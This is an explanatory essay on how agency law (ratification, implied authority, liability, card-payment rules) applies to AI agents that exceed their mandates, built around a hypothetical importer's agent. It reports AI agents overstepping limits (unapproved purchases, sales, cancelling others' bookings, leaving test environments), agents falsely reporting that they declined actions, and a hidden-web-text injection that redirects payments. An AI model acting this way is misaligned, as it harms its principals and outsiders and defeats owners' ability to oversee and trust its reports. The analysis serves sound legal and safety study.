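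The owner's knowledge depends on the report being accurate, and some agents in AgentAbstain's tests took an action and then claimed to have declined it. The owner should therefore compare the report with records that the agent can't edit, such as the bank's list of payments and the mail server's list of sent messages. Software could match most of the 900 entries automatically, leaving the owner to review the discrepancies. The agent's own log shouldn't count as the owner's knowledge merely because it is stored on the firm's computer, since the knowledge requirement would then protect nobody.

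### Silence and keeping the benefit

The owner's silence at sea can't ratify anything, because the owner didn't know what had happened. In *King v. Rea*, a principal had come home on June 1, and the dispute concerned their silence until September 10. The court asked when the principal had learned the facts, or enough of them that they should have found out the rest. The importer's time to object starts to run on day ten at the earliest.

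After that, silence can count as approval. In the US Supreme Court's *Law v. Cross* (1861), the shipowner Law told his agent Cross to buy coal at Valparaíso for a steamer. Coal was scarce there, so Cross bought it a day's sail up the coast. The steamer arrived late and damaged and took on other coal, and Cross sent the unused coal to San Francisco. Cross promptly told Law about all this. By the time the coal arrived, its price there had fallen, and Law's local representative refused to accept it.

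The court upheld a verdict of $15,933.79 for Cross, which also covered another cargo. Once Law knew what Cross had done, he had to reject it within a reasonable time. He couldn't stay silent while he waited to see whether the coal became profitable, then keep it or disown it accordingly. The representative's refusal didn't help Law, because nobody had shown that he had authority to reject the purchase. The importer's mandate has a similar gap, since it lets the accountant approve things but doesn't mention rejecting them.

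How much time is reasonable depends on who the delay could hurt. According to *Kendall v. Earl*, a principal who knows the facts must act more promptly if innocent outsiders may suffer or the principal is benefiting from the act. German law lets the third party force a decision. If the repair firm asked the owner to confirm the maintenance plan, two weeks without a reply would count as a refusal. An early draft of the Principles of European Contract Law treated silence after such a request as approval, but a later version reversed this.

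A principal's silence approves only those of the agent's actions that the principal knows about. In the US Supreme Court's *Feild v. Farrington* (1870), a cotton owner said he had told his selling agents to sell before the price fell further. In November 1865, they wrote that they hadn't sold, that cotton was fetching 43 to 44 cents a pound, and that they would have to sell unless he sent more cotton or cash. He deliberately didn't answer, and they held the cotton for nearly ten months before selling it for 20 to 30 cents. The court held that his silence approved the delay before the letter but was "a condonation of past neglect, not a permission given for future negligence." A jury would have to decide whether the later delay was reasonable.

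Using the benefit is usually better evidence of approval than silence, provided the principal could have refused it. If the agent overpays for fish and the owner sells the fish knowing this, the owner has ratified the purchase. The cold store is different because the owner can't give back a repair. In *Forman v The Liddesdale* (1900), an agent approved changes to a ship's repairs without authority, and the court held that the shipowner didn't ratify the changes by later selling the repaired ship. Storing fish in the repaired cold store doesn't ratify the repair either, although paying the invoice with full knowledge probably would. Booking a free service visit under the maintenance plan would be strong evidence that the owner had accepted the plan.

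Even taking money because of an unauthorized act may not be enough to ratify it. DeMott describes *Siener v. Zeff* (2008), in which a lawyer settled a client's injury claim for $25,000 without permission and stole the money. The client recovered $25,000 from a fund that protects lawyers' clients. The court held that this didn't clearly ratify the settlement, since nothing the client signed referred to approving it. By the same reasoning, an importer wouldn't approve the repair by claiming the bill back from its AI provider.

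### What the report should contain

Section 8.06 of the American Law Institute's Restatement requires an agent seeking consent to an otherwise disloyal act to disclose all material facts that it knows or should know would reasonably affect the principal's judgment. The consent must also concern a specific act or a specified type of act. An AI agent asking for ratification should meet the same standard and list the exceptions before the routine actions.

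| What the owner needs to know | Repair | Maintenance plan |
|---|---|---|
| Limit exceeded | Not a permitted act, and €1,000 over the order limit | Not a permitted act |
| Reason | Two thermometers showed a failure and €40,000 of stock was at risk | The firm offered a free month |
| Attempts at contact | Called the accountant twice and the shipping company once | None |
| Alternatives | Dry ice for €900, available that night | Decide on day ten |
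| What the owner can still undo | Nothing, as the work is complete | Everything, as the firm has done no work under the plan |

The table makes the decision fairly easy. The agent had a serious reason for the repair and tried to reach someone about it, though it passed over a cheaper option. It had no reason to accept the maintenance plan before the owner returned.

An agent is most likely to leave out the row on alternatives, whether or not it means to mislead. A report that said only "emergency repair saved €40,000 of stock" would be accurate but would hide the dry ice alternative. Each entry should link to its evidence, such as the sensor readings, the call log and the emails. The agent shouldn't wait until day ten to send the report. An accountant who read about the maintenance plan on day six could have told the firm that the owner hadn't agreed to it.

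### How approval spreads

Ratifying one act doesn't authorize the next, but the ratification becomes one of the past dealings that can shape implied authority, according to a comment to section 2.02 that DeMott quotes. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court expressed a similar idea in 1840, when it compared a firm that had repeatedly honored bills drawn on its credit to a master who recognizes a servant's authority to run up debts by paying the earlier ones.

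An agent's implied authority can therefore grow without the owner deciding to enlarge it. Suppose the owner accepts any order up to 20% above the largest one they have already accepted. Starting from €5,000, four approvals can raise the largest accepted order to €6,000, €7,200, €8,640 and then €10,368, although the owner would have refused to double the limit in one step.

The same drift could occur in an AI agent's memory. After the owner pays for the repair, the agent might save the note "owner approved €6,000 emergency repair." A later summary could shorten this to "owner approves repairs above the limit," and another to "limit is flexible." Each summary drops a condition, and the agent may eventually rely on a permission that nobody gave. A human manager's memory can fail in the same way, but an agent can copy its notes to other agents in seconds.

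Training could spread the error much further. If a developer rewards a model whenever users approve its work, and users approve oversteps that turn out well, the model may learn that limits matter less than results. It would then apply that lesson to users who had never approved an overstep. Treating a lack of complaints as approval would be worse, since many users won't have noticed the overstep.

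The software can record the approval narrowly, for example as "owner accepted this repair on day ten; the limit is still €5,000." It should keep the limit in the mandate, where the agent can't change it. The agent can still take a pattern of approvals into account. After the third approved repair, it could ask whether the owner wants to raise the limit for repairs, so that any increase is the owner's deliberate decision.

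### Good results from bad decisions

Ratification lets a principal adopt a useful act that the agent had no authority to take. Without it, the repair firm might have no contract to enforce and the importer no warranty on its compressor, even though both were happy with the work. DeMott also points out that many agents who exceed their authority are mistaken, so approval often repairs an honest error.

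But an owner who approves whatever turned out well will also approve bad gambles that happened to pay off. Suppose an agent exceeds its limit for an 80% chance of gaining €3,000 and a 20% chance of losing €20,000. The gamble loses €1,600 on average, but 80% of the time the owner returns to find a profit. If the agent learns only from the owner's reaction, it will usually learn to take such gambles again.

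One answer is to accept the result and still treat the act as a breach. The law makes this difficult because ratification normally releases the agent from the principal's claims. In *Rakestraw*, Joyce learned of the forgery within days but took no action for three years. During that time she went to the supermarket daily, and the business paid some of her taxes. After the business and the marriage failed, she won $30,000 from William and Rodrigues, a friend of his who had helped get the forged document notarized. The California Supreme Court reversed the judgment against Rodrigues because Joyce had given up her claim against him by ratifying the loan.

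Under section 4.02 of the Restatement, ratification does not release the agent if the principal ratified to avoid a loss, or if the agent obtained the ratification by misrepresentation. French and Belgian law let a principal ratify while expressly reserving claims against the agent, and DeMott reports that English law lets a principal ratify for one purpose but not another.

An AI agent has no liability to be released from, so the owner can ratify its act and still keep the breach on record. The result in *Rakestraw* is still a warning, because a company that supplied the agent might argue that ratification released the company from liability. The importer's owner can reduce that risk by stating in writing that the firm accepts the repair, doesn't excuse the breach of the limit, and keeps any claims against others.

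The record should include every overstep, even those the owner ratified. If the agent took the earlier gamble ten times and the owner deleted the successes, the record would show about two oversteps instead of ten, making the agent look far more careful than it was. The repair saved the stock, but the owner should judge the decision by what the agent knew that night, and it knew about the dry ice. The owner can pay the €6,000, refuse the maintenance plan in writing that day, and add dry ice to the next mandate.

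## Who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its limits

An owner who refuses to ratify an agent's act may still lose money from it, and so may the outsider who dealt with the agent. If an importer's agent sells €40,000 of stock for €25,000 and the sale binds the importer, the importer loses €15,000. If the sale doesn't bind the importer, the buyer gets its money back but loses a €15,000 bargain. Whichever of them bears the loss could try to recover it from a human agent.

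### What a human agent owes

Section 8.09 of the Restatement requires agents to stay within their actual authority. An agent who breaks this duty must compensate the principal for the loss, even if they meant well. The principal can also dismiss the agent, sometimes withhold their pay, and claim any secret commission they took.

The buyer's claim comes from *Collen v Wright* (1857). Wright, a land agent, agreed to lease a farm to Collen on the landowner's behalf. He honestly believed he had authority, but he didn't, so Collen lost when he sued the landowner. Wright had died by then, so Collen sued his executors. The English court held that anyone who makes a contract as an agent impliedly promises that they have authority. Wright's estate had to pay Collen's losses, including the cost of the failed lawsuit.

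This promise doesn't depend on fault. The solicitors in *Yonge v Toynbee* had to pay although they didn't know that their client had lost capacity. This is hard on an agent whose principal can't be reached, because the agent guarantees a fact it can't check. Under the gentler American rule, an agent without notice of the principal's incapacity hasn't broken any promise. An agent can also avoid making the promise by telling the other side that it may lack authority.

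If the importer's agent were a human purchasing manager, a buyer who lost the stock could therefore claim €15,000 from the manager. The buyer could probably do so even if it should have checked the manager's authority, because under the Restatement the claim fails only if the buyer actually knew that the manager lacked authority.

### When the employer pays

An agent can also harm someone who never dealt with it, as the gym agent did. Suppose the importer's agent cancels another firm's booking at the port to get an earlier unloading slot, and that firm loses €8,000 of fish. If a human employee had done this, the importer would probably have to pay, because employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit within the scope of their employment.

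An employer usually can't avoid liability for an employee's act by having forbidden it. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a driver pulled across the road to block a rival's omnibus and damaged it. The company had given its drivers written orders not to obstruct other omnibuses. The court held that the company was still liable if the driver was doing its work, however badly. An employer isn't liable if the employee was acting entirely for their own purposes, which an English judge in 1834 called "a frolic of his own."

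An employer who pays for harm caused by an employee may be able to recover the money from that employee. In *Lister v Romford Ice and Cold Storage* (1957), a lorry driver injured his father, who worked for the same company. The company's insurer paid the father, then sued the son in the company's name to recover the money. The House of Lords allowed the claim, but British insurers later agreed not to bring such claims in ordinary cases.

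These rules don't apply directly to software, which can't be an employee. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, wrote in 2026 that the general principles still point toward holding the people and companies behind an AI agent liable. But the comparison with employment doesn't settle which company is liable. Employers are liable for their employees partly because they control how the work is done. Someone who hires a plumbing firm usually isn't liable for its plumber's careless driving, because the firm controls the plumber. A user who rents an AI agent sets the goal and grants access, while the supplier determines most of the agent's behavior. On that view, the user is more like the plumbing firm's customer than the plumber's employer.

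### An agent with no money and nothing to fear

Because software owns nothing, an AI agent can't compensate the importer, honor an implied promise to the buyer or reimburse an employer. Cancelling its subscription stops further harm but doesn't return the €15,000.

Many human agents couldn't pay €15,000 either, but most would try hard to avoid owing it or losing their job. Developers can train a model to avoid overstepping, which may work better than a threat, but a court judgment against a particular AI agent wouldn't train the model. A judgment can change an AI agent's behavior only if it is made against someone who can retrain the model, restrict its access or stop using it.

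### The case for making the user pay

Dalley, in *A Theory of Agency Law* (2011), argues that a principal who chooses to act through an agent "must bear the foreseeable consequences created by that choice." Dalley's moral reason is that people shouldn't keep the gains from an activity while leaving others with its costs, and the economic reason is that they will choose better if they have to count both. In return, whoever carries the risk is entitled to the benefit.

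Dalley describes agency as a technology that lets people do more than they could alone. On this view, the law should assign the consequences as if the principal had acted personally. Responsibility comes from the decision to use an agent at all, whether or not the agent was a good choice. Dalley wrote about human agents, but the argument carries over easily to AI agents. The importer's owner went to sea because the agent could keep the business running, and a bad purchase or sale was a foreseeable risk.

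The usual objection to making users pay for every overstep is that they can't see or control how a model behaves. The importer can set a limit for its agent but can't inspect or retrain the model, and may not hear when the supplier changes it. Making users pay would therefore give them a reason to use fewer agents but no way to improve them.

Part of this objection also applies to human agents, since an employer can't see inside a purchasing manager's head. Dalley's principle also applies to suppliers, who choose to sell agents and profit from them, so they should bear some of the foreseeable cost too. If a developer's hidden instructions steered the agent toward a firm that paid it a commission, the developer profited and the user couldn't have foreseen the loss, so Dalley's reasoning is a good argument for making the developer pay.

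### Other candidates

The business that deploys an agent often has more control over it than the person using it. Brinsa gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to help with a customer's complaint and wants only a draft reply. The employer has connected the agent to customer records and outgoing email, and the application's developer has set it to send messages without confirmation. If the agent then discloses private information, the employee's request is only a small part of the cause. The employer could have restricted the agent's access, and the developer could have required confirmation.

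The best reason to make the developer pay is that it can often prevent the same mistake for thousands of customers at once. It also knows more about the risk, or could find out by testing. But developers don't know what each customer's agent can reach. A model maker can't tell, for example, that the importer gave a purchasing agent the firm's only email address. And a small application company, like the agent itself, may be unable to pay a large claim.

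Third parties bear the loss when a contract doesn't bind the principal. That can be fair to a buyer who ignored obvious warning signs, but it is much harder to justify for the firm that lost its unloading slot, which never chose to deal with an agent and could do almost nothing to protect itself.

An insurer can compensate anyone who suffers a loss, as long as it can estimate the risk. Suppose 1,000 importers each have a 1% chance per year of a €15,000 loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects about €150,000 of claims per year, and in most years it will receive between 4 and 16 claims. If instead there is a 1% chance per year that a faulty update makes every agent fail at once, the average is the same, but a year with such a failure costs €15 million. The insurer would have to hold far more capital to cover that year, and charge higher premiums.

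*What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes an Agentic Risk Standard, which would offer protections like those of escrow, insurance and clearinghouses. Researchers from Microsoft Research, Columbia University, Google DeepMind and two other organizations proposed it in April 2026. The article opens with a user who asks an agent to convert $10,000 into Canadian dollars and loses it all when the agent makes a leveraged bet. According to the article, nobody had to repay such a user at the time.

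Providers of automated trading still take roughly this approach. Finder's *Is Agentic Trading Safe?* reports that every provider it covers leaves the user with the losses if the agent gets a trade wrong.

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, consider whether whoever deploys an agent should be strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of carelessness. They warn that this could discourage people from using agents unless deployers have practical ways to manage and insure the risk. That seems right for a small firm, but the lack of insurance is also a reason for a large supplier to sell fewer agents until insurers will cover them.

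### California, the FTC and the EU

Since January 1, 2026, section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, called it a "simple but powerful guardrail" in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

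The statute removes one defense but doesn't make anyone automatically liable. Someone suing over the lost unloading slot would still need a legal ground for the claim, such as the general duty of ordinary care described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault.

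Blycha and colleagues argue that the foreseeability defense depends on whether someone could foresee the *kind* of harm, not exactly how it would come about. A company therefore can't rely on the defense just by saying that the agent acted autonomously and nobody could have predicted what it would do. Published incidents have already shown that agents exceed their instructions and take irreversible actions, so an importer that gives an agent access to a port's booking system can't excuse itself by saying it never imagined this particular cancellation.

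Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), made a similar argument at a Reuters event on September 25, 2026. He objected to describing AI agents as if they were people, and said that when companies had claimed a system escaped human control, the records showed it was following someone's instructions. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, reads the remarks as a sign that companies will need detailed logs of who authorized each task and what limits applied. By early October, the FTC had reportedly opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI evaluator METR, partly about agents that operated outside their test environments.

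Ferguson is right that calling software "rogue" doesn't explain who gave it access, but his account of the records doesn't fit every case. PocketOS had given its coding agent explicit safety rules, and the agent broke them. AuthorizationBench found many similar oversteps in its tests. A company can be responsible for an agent that disobeyed its instructions, so responsibility shouldn't depend on showing that the agent obeyed.

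Brinsa also notes that Ferguson's position isn't law. Ferguson's earlier record suggests a narrower view of developers' liability. In 2024, he dissented from an FTC case against Rytr, an AI writing service that could produce fake reviews. He thought the provider of a tool with lawful uses should be liable only if it knew or had reason to know that the customer would use it unlawfully. FTC action may not compensate the importer either, because in 2021 the Supreme Court took away the agency's main way of winning refunds for consumers in court.

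A pending lawsuit also concerns a developer's duty to the public. California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that it had developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and had misled the public about safety. Blycha and colleagues treat the case as a test of how much care AI providers owe.

The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that US hacking laws are poorly suited to AI agents because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires a person to act intentionally, Zweifel-Keegan reports. Senators Hawley and Murphy have proposed extending the federal law to developers and operators whose agents recklessly cause damage.

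The European Union has gone further by classifying software as a product in its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024. The directive makes a manufacturer liable for harm from a defective product without proof of carelessness. Member states must put it into national law by December 9, 2026, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. When judging whether a product is defective, a court must consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after sale. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove.

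The Directive still wouldn't help the importer. Only individuals can claim under it, and only for injury, damage to property or loss of data. It excludes property used solely for business, and money lost in a bad sale isn't property damage. A family might have a claim if its AI agent turned off a freezer and ruined €300 of food, but would need another legal basis to recover €300 the agent spent on food they hadn't asked for. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive on claims against careless AI providers and users, but withdrew it in 2025.

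### Payments by an agent the user chose

The investor Jason Yeh asked an AI assistant called Instinct to find open dinner reservations. It booked a table, which left him with a $200 cancellation fee he had never approved (Vogel, 2026, *EqualAI CEO*). People in this position often turn to their bank because payment law limits what customers lose to unauthorized charges, but the law defines "unauthorized" narrowly.

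Regulation E governs debit cards and transfers from personal accounts in the United States. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* defines an unauthorized transfer as one that "a person other than the consumer" starts without actual authority and that brings the consumer no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave the card or login. Under an official comment, if a family member or coworker exceeds the authority they were given, the consumer is "fully liable" until the consumer tells the bank that this person may no longer make transfers.

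The comment doesn't mention AI agents, and the rule defines a person as a human or an organization. Even so, a purchase by an agent the consumer chose probably isn't unauthorized, however far the agent exceeded its instructions. If the agent is only a tool, the consumer started the transfer. If the law treats the company that runs the agent as the actor, the consumer gave that company the login.

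The result should be different if a criminal hijacks the agent. Suppose text hidden on a web page tricks the agent into sending $500 to whoever planted it. An outsider with no permission has caused the transfer, much as if they had obtained the card by fraud. But the bank could argue that the customer's own agent sent the money, so even this case isn't certain.

A separate rule, Regulation Z, limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorized use to $50. According to the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, a use is unauthorized only if the person had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit. Here, too, a cardholder who lends someone a card is liable for that person's overspending until the cardholder notifies the card company.

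Under a different, more promising comment, the cardholder owes nothing, not even the $50, if someone without authority orders goods online using only the card's number and the details printed on it. AI agents often pay this way. But the comment is about people with no authority, so it probably doesn't help a user who gave the agent a card for groceries if the agent bought a television. It might help a user who asked an agent only to compare flights, if the agent found a card number in an old email and bought a ticket, because the user never gave it the card to spend with.

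Credit card holders can also dispute a charge for goods they didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed, so an agent's wrong purchase may be easier to contest on a credit card than on a debit card. A small firm like the importer would get more from the credit card rule as well, since it covers business cards, whereas Regulation E covers only personal accounts. (European payment law also asks whether the payer consented, and lets banks agree on weaker protection with business customers.)

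Paying a card bill without reading it can make a principal liable for an agent's unauthorized charges. In a case on FindLaw, Moore, an employee of the architecture firm DBI, ran up personal charges on the firm's American Express card without actual or implied authority. The federal appeals court in Washington held in 2004 that DBI had given her apparent authority by repeatedly paying statements that listed her charges, though this didn't cover the earliest ones. An owner at sea whose card bill is paid automatically could give an agent apparent authority in the same way without seeing any statements.

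In November 2026, Wells Fargo told its customers that they are responsible for what their AI agents do with their money, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026). That month, American Express was the only card provider offering protection against an agent's incorrect purchases, according to Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*

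Banks reasonably complain that they usually can't see what the customer told the agent. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that speakers at a banking conference discussed how banks could verify this. An enforcement attorney from New York argued there that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. Signed mandates like AP2's would help show whether it did. But Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) points out that AP2's records don't get the user's money back. They would help a user win a dispute only if some rule made the bank or the AI provider pay when the records showed that the agent had exceeded its instructions.

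### After someone finds the overstep

Under both American payment rules, a customer who gave someone access stays liable for that person's spending until the bank is told that the access has ended. Telling the bank is therefore urgent, even if the customer can't recover what the agent has already spent. The credit card rule doesn't require the notice to come from the cardholder, so the importer's accountant could send it while the owner is at sea.

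Oversteps often take a long time to surface. Vogel cites a public record of 59 incidents since July 2025. The median incident took 70 days to surface, and security controls detected only 11 of the 59. An agent that makes one unwanted €100 payment a week would spend €1,000 in 70 days.

eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* limits what a consumer can owe when a transfer really is unauthorized, as with a stolen card. The limit is generally $50 if the consumer reports the loss within two business days of learning of it, and $500 if they report later. They can owe more if they ignore a statement for over 60 days. The bank must extend these deadlines if something like a long trip or hospital stay caused the delay.

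Suppose the accountant learns on day five that the agent has agreed to sell the stock and that the buyer's lorry will arrive at noon. The accountant should first stop the agent by withdrawing its access to email and payments, because an instruction to stop might not reach it in time. The accountant should leave alone any protective order already on its way, such as the dry ice.

Next, the firm needs to call the buyer before noon to say it disputes the sale, and it should call the bank and the AI supplier the same day. It should also send the owner a message, even if they can't read it yet. A human agent who discovers their own mistake must tell the principal, and an AI agent should do the same without being asked.

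Before anyone resets the agent, someone also has to save the evidence, including the agent's instructions, log and model version, the emails and the bank's records. Screenshots help a consumer, but a firm should export the full log, since the dispute may depend on what the agent had read an hour earlier. Vogel's organization, EqualAI, ran a simulated crisis with executives and found that the fictional company's records lacked the detail needed to reconstruct what its agent had done, and that its contracts with suppliers didn't settle who was responsible.

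Reversing the damage comes after that, and a person should approve each step, because an agent trying to repair a mistake may well make another. The gym agent couldn't restore the booking it had cancelled. The accountant can cancel the lorry, but cancelling every order the agent placed that week would punish suppliers who did nothing wrong.

Before restarting the agent, the firm should narrow its authority to address what went wrong. Adding "do not sell stock" to the mandate helps, but sending all offers for the stock to the accountant is better because the agent then has no offer to accept.

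### The importer's €15,000

If nobody notices in time, and the importer has often let its agent sell large lots from the same address, the sale binds the importer. The buyer keeps the stock and the importer loses €15,000. Who finally pays depends on whether the law treats the agent as the importer's tool or as a worker provided by the AI supplier.

If the agent is a tool, the importer made a bad sale and bears the loss. The importer can claim from the supplier only if the supplier broke its contract, for example by failing to apply a limit it had promised to enforce. Software contracts often cap such claims at a year's fees, which would be €2,400 at €200 per month.

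The alternative is to hold the supplier liable when the agent exceeds its limits, much as an employer is liable for an employee's actions, and to reduce the damages if the customer was also at fault. No court has established this as a general rule for AI agents. A court applying it might assign 40% of the blame to an importer that let its purchasing agent use an email account through which the agent could sell everything.

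| Approach | Importer bears | Supplier bears |
|---|---|---|
| Tool, no breach of contract | €15,000 | €0 |
| Tool, breach of contract with a cap | €12,600 | €2,400 |
| Supplier liable like an employer, importer 40% at fault | €6,000 | €9,000 |

The choice of who bears the loss also affects how many losses occur. In the earlier example, 1,000 importers each have a 1% chance of losing €15,000 in a year. Suppose the supplier could halve that risk by spending €20,000 a year on better checks, and each importer could halve it again by spending €10 a year to have the accountant review offers. Both precautions are worth taking. Even if every importer already has offers reviewed, the supplier's checks would prevent 2.5 losses a year, worth €37,500.

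Under the tool approach, the supplier would save at most €6,000 by preventing those losses, so it has no financial reason to spend €20,000 on the checks. If it is liable like an employer, it would save €22,500, which is more than the checks cost. Each importer would still save about €15 a year by spending €10 on care, because it carries 40% of any loss. If the supplier had to cover everything, importers would save nothing by being careful. The supplier would add its costs to the price, so importers would still bear much of the expense, but they would have fewer losses to pay for.

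These figures are invented, and a supplier that could reduce the risk only slightly would have much less reason to pay. But the comparison supports sharing the loss when each side controls something the other can't. The importer's share should be smaller if it wrote a clear limit that the supplier's software was supposed to enforce, and larger if it left the matter open. In this case, the mandate didn't mention selling, but the supplier would cite the earlier sales to argue that the agent hadn't exceeded its authority.
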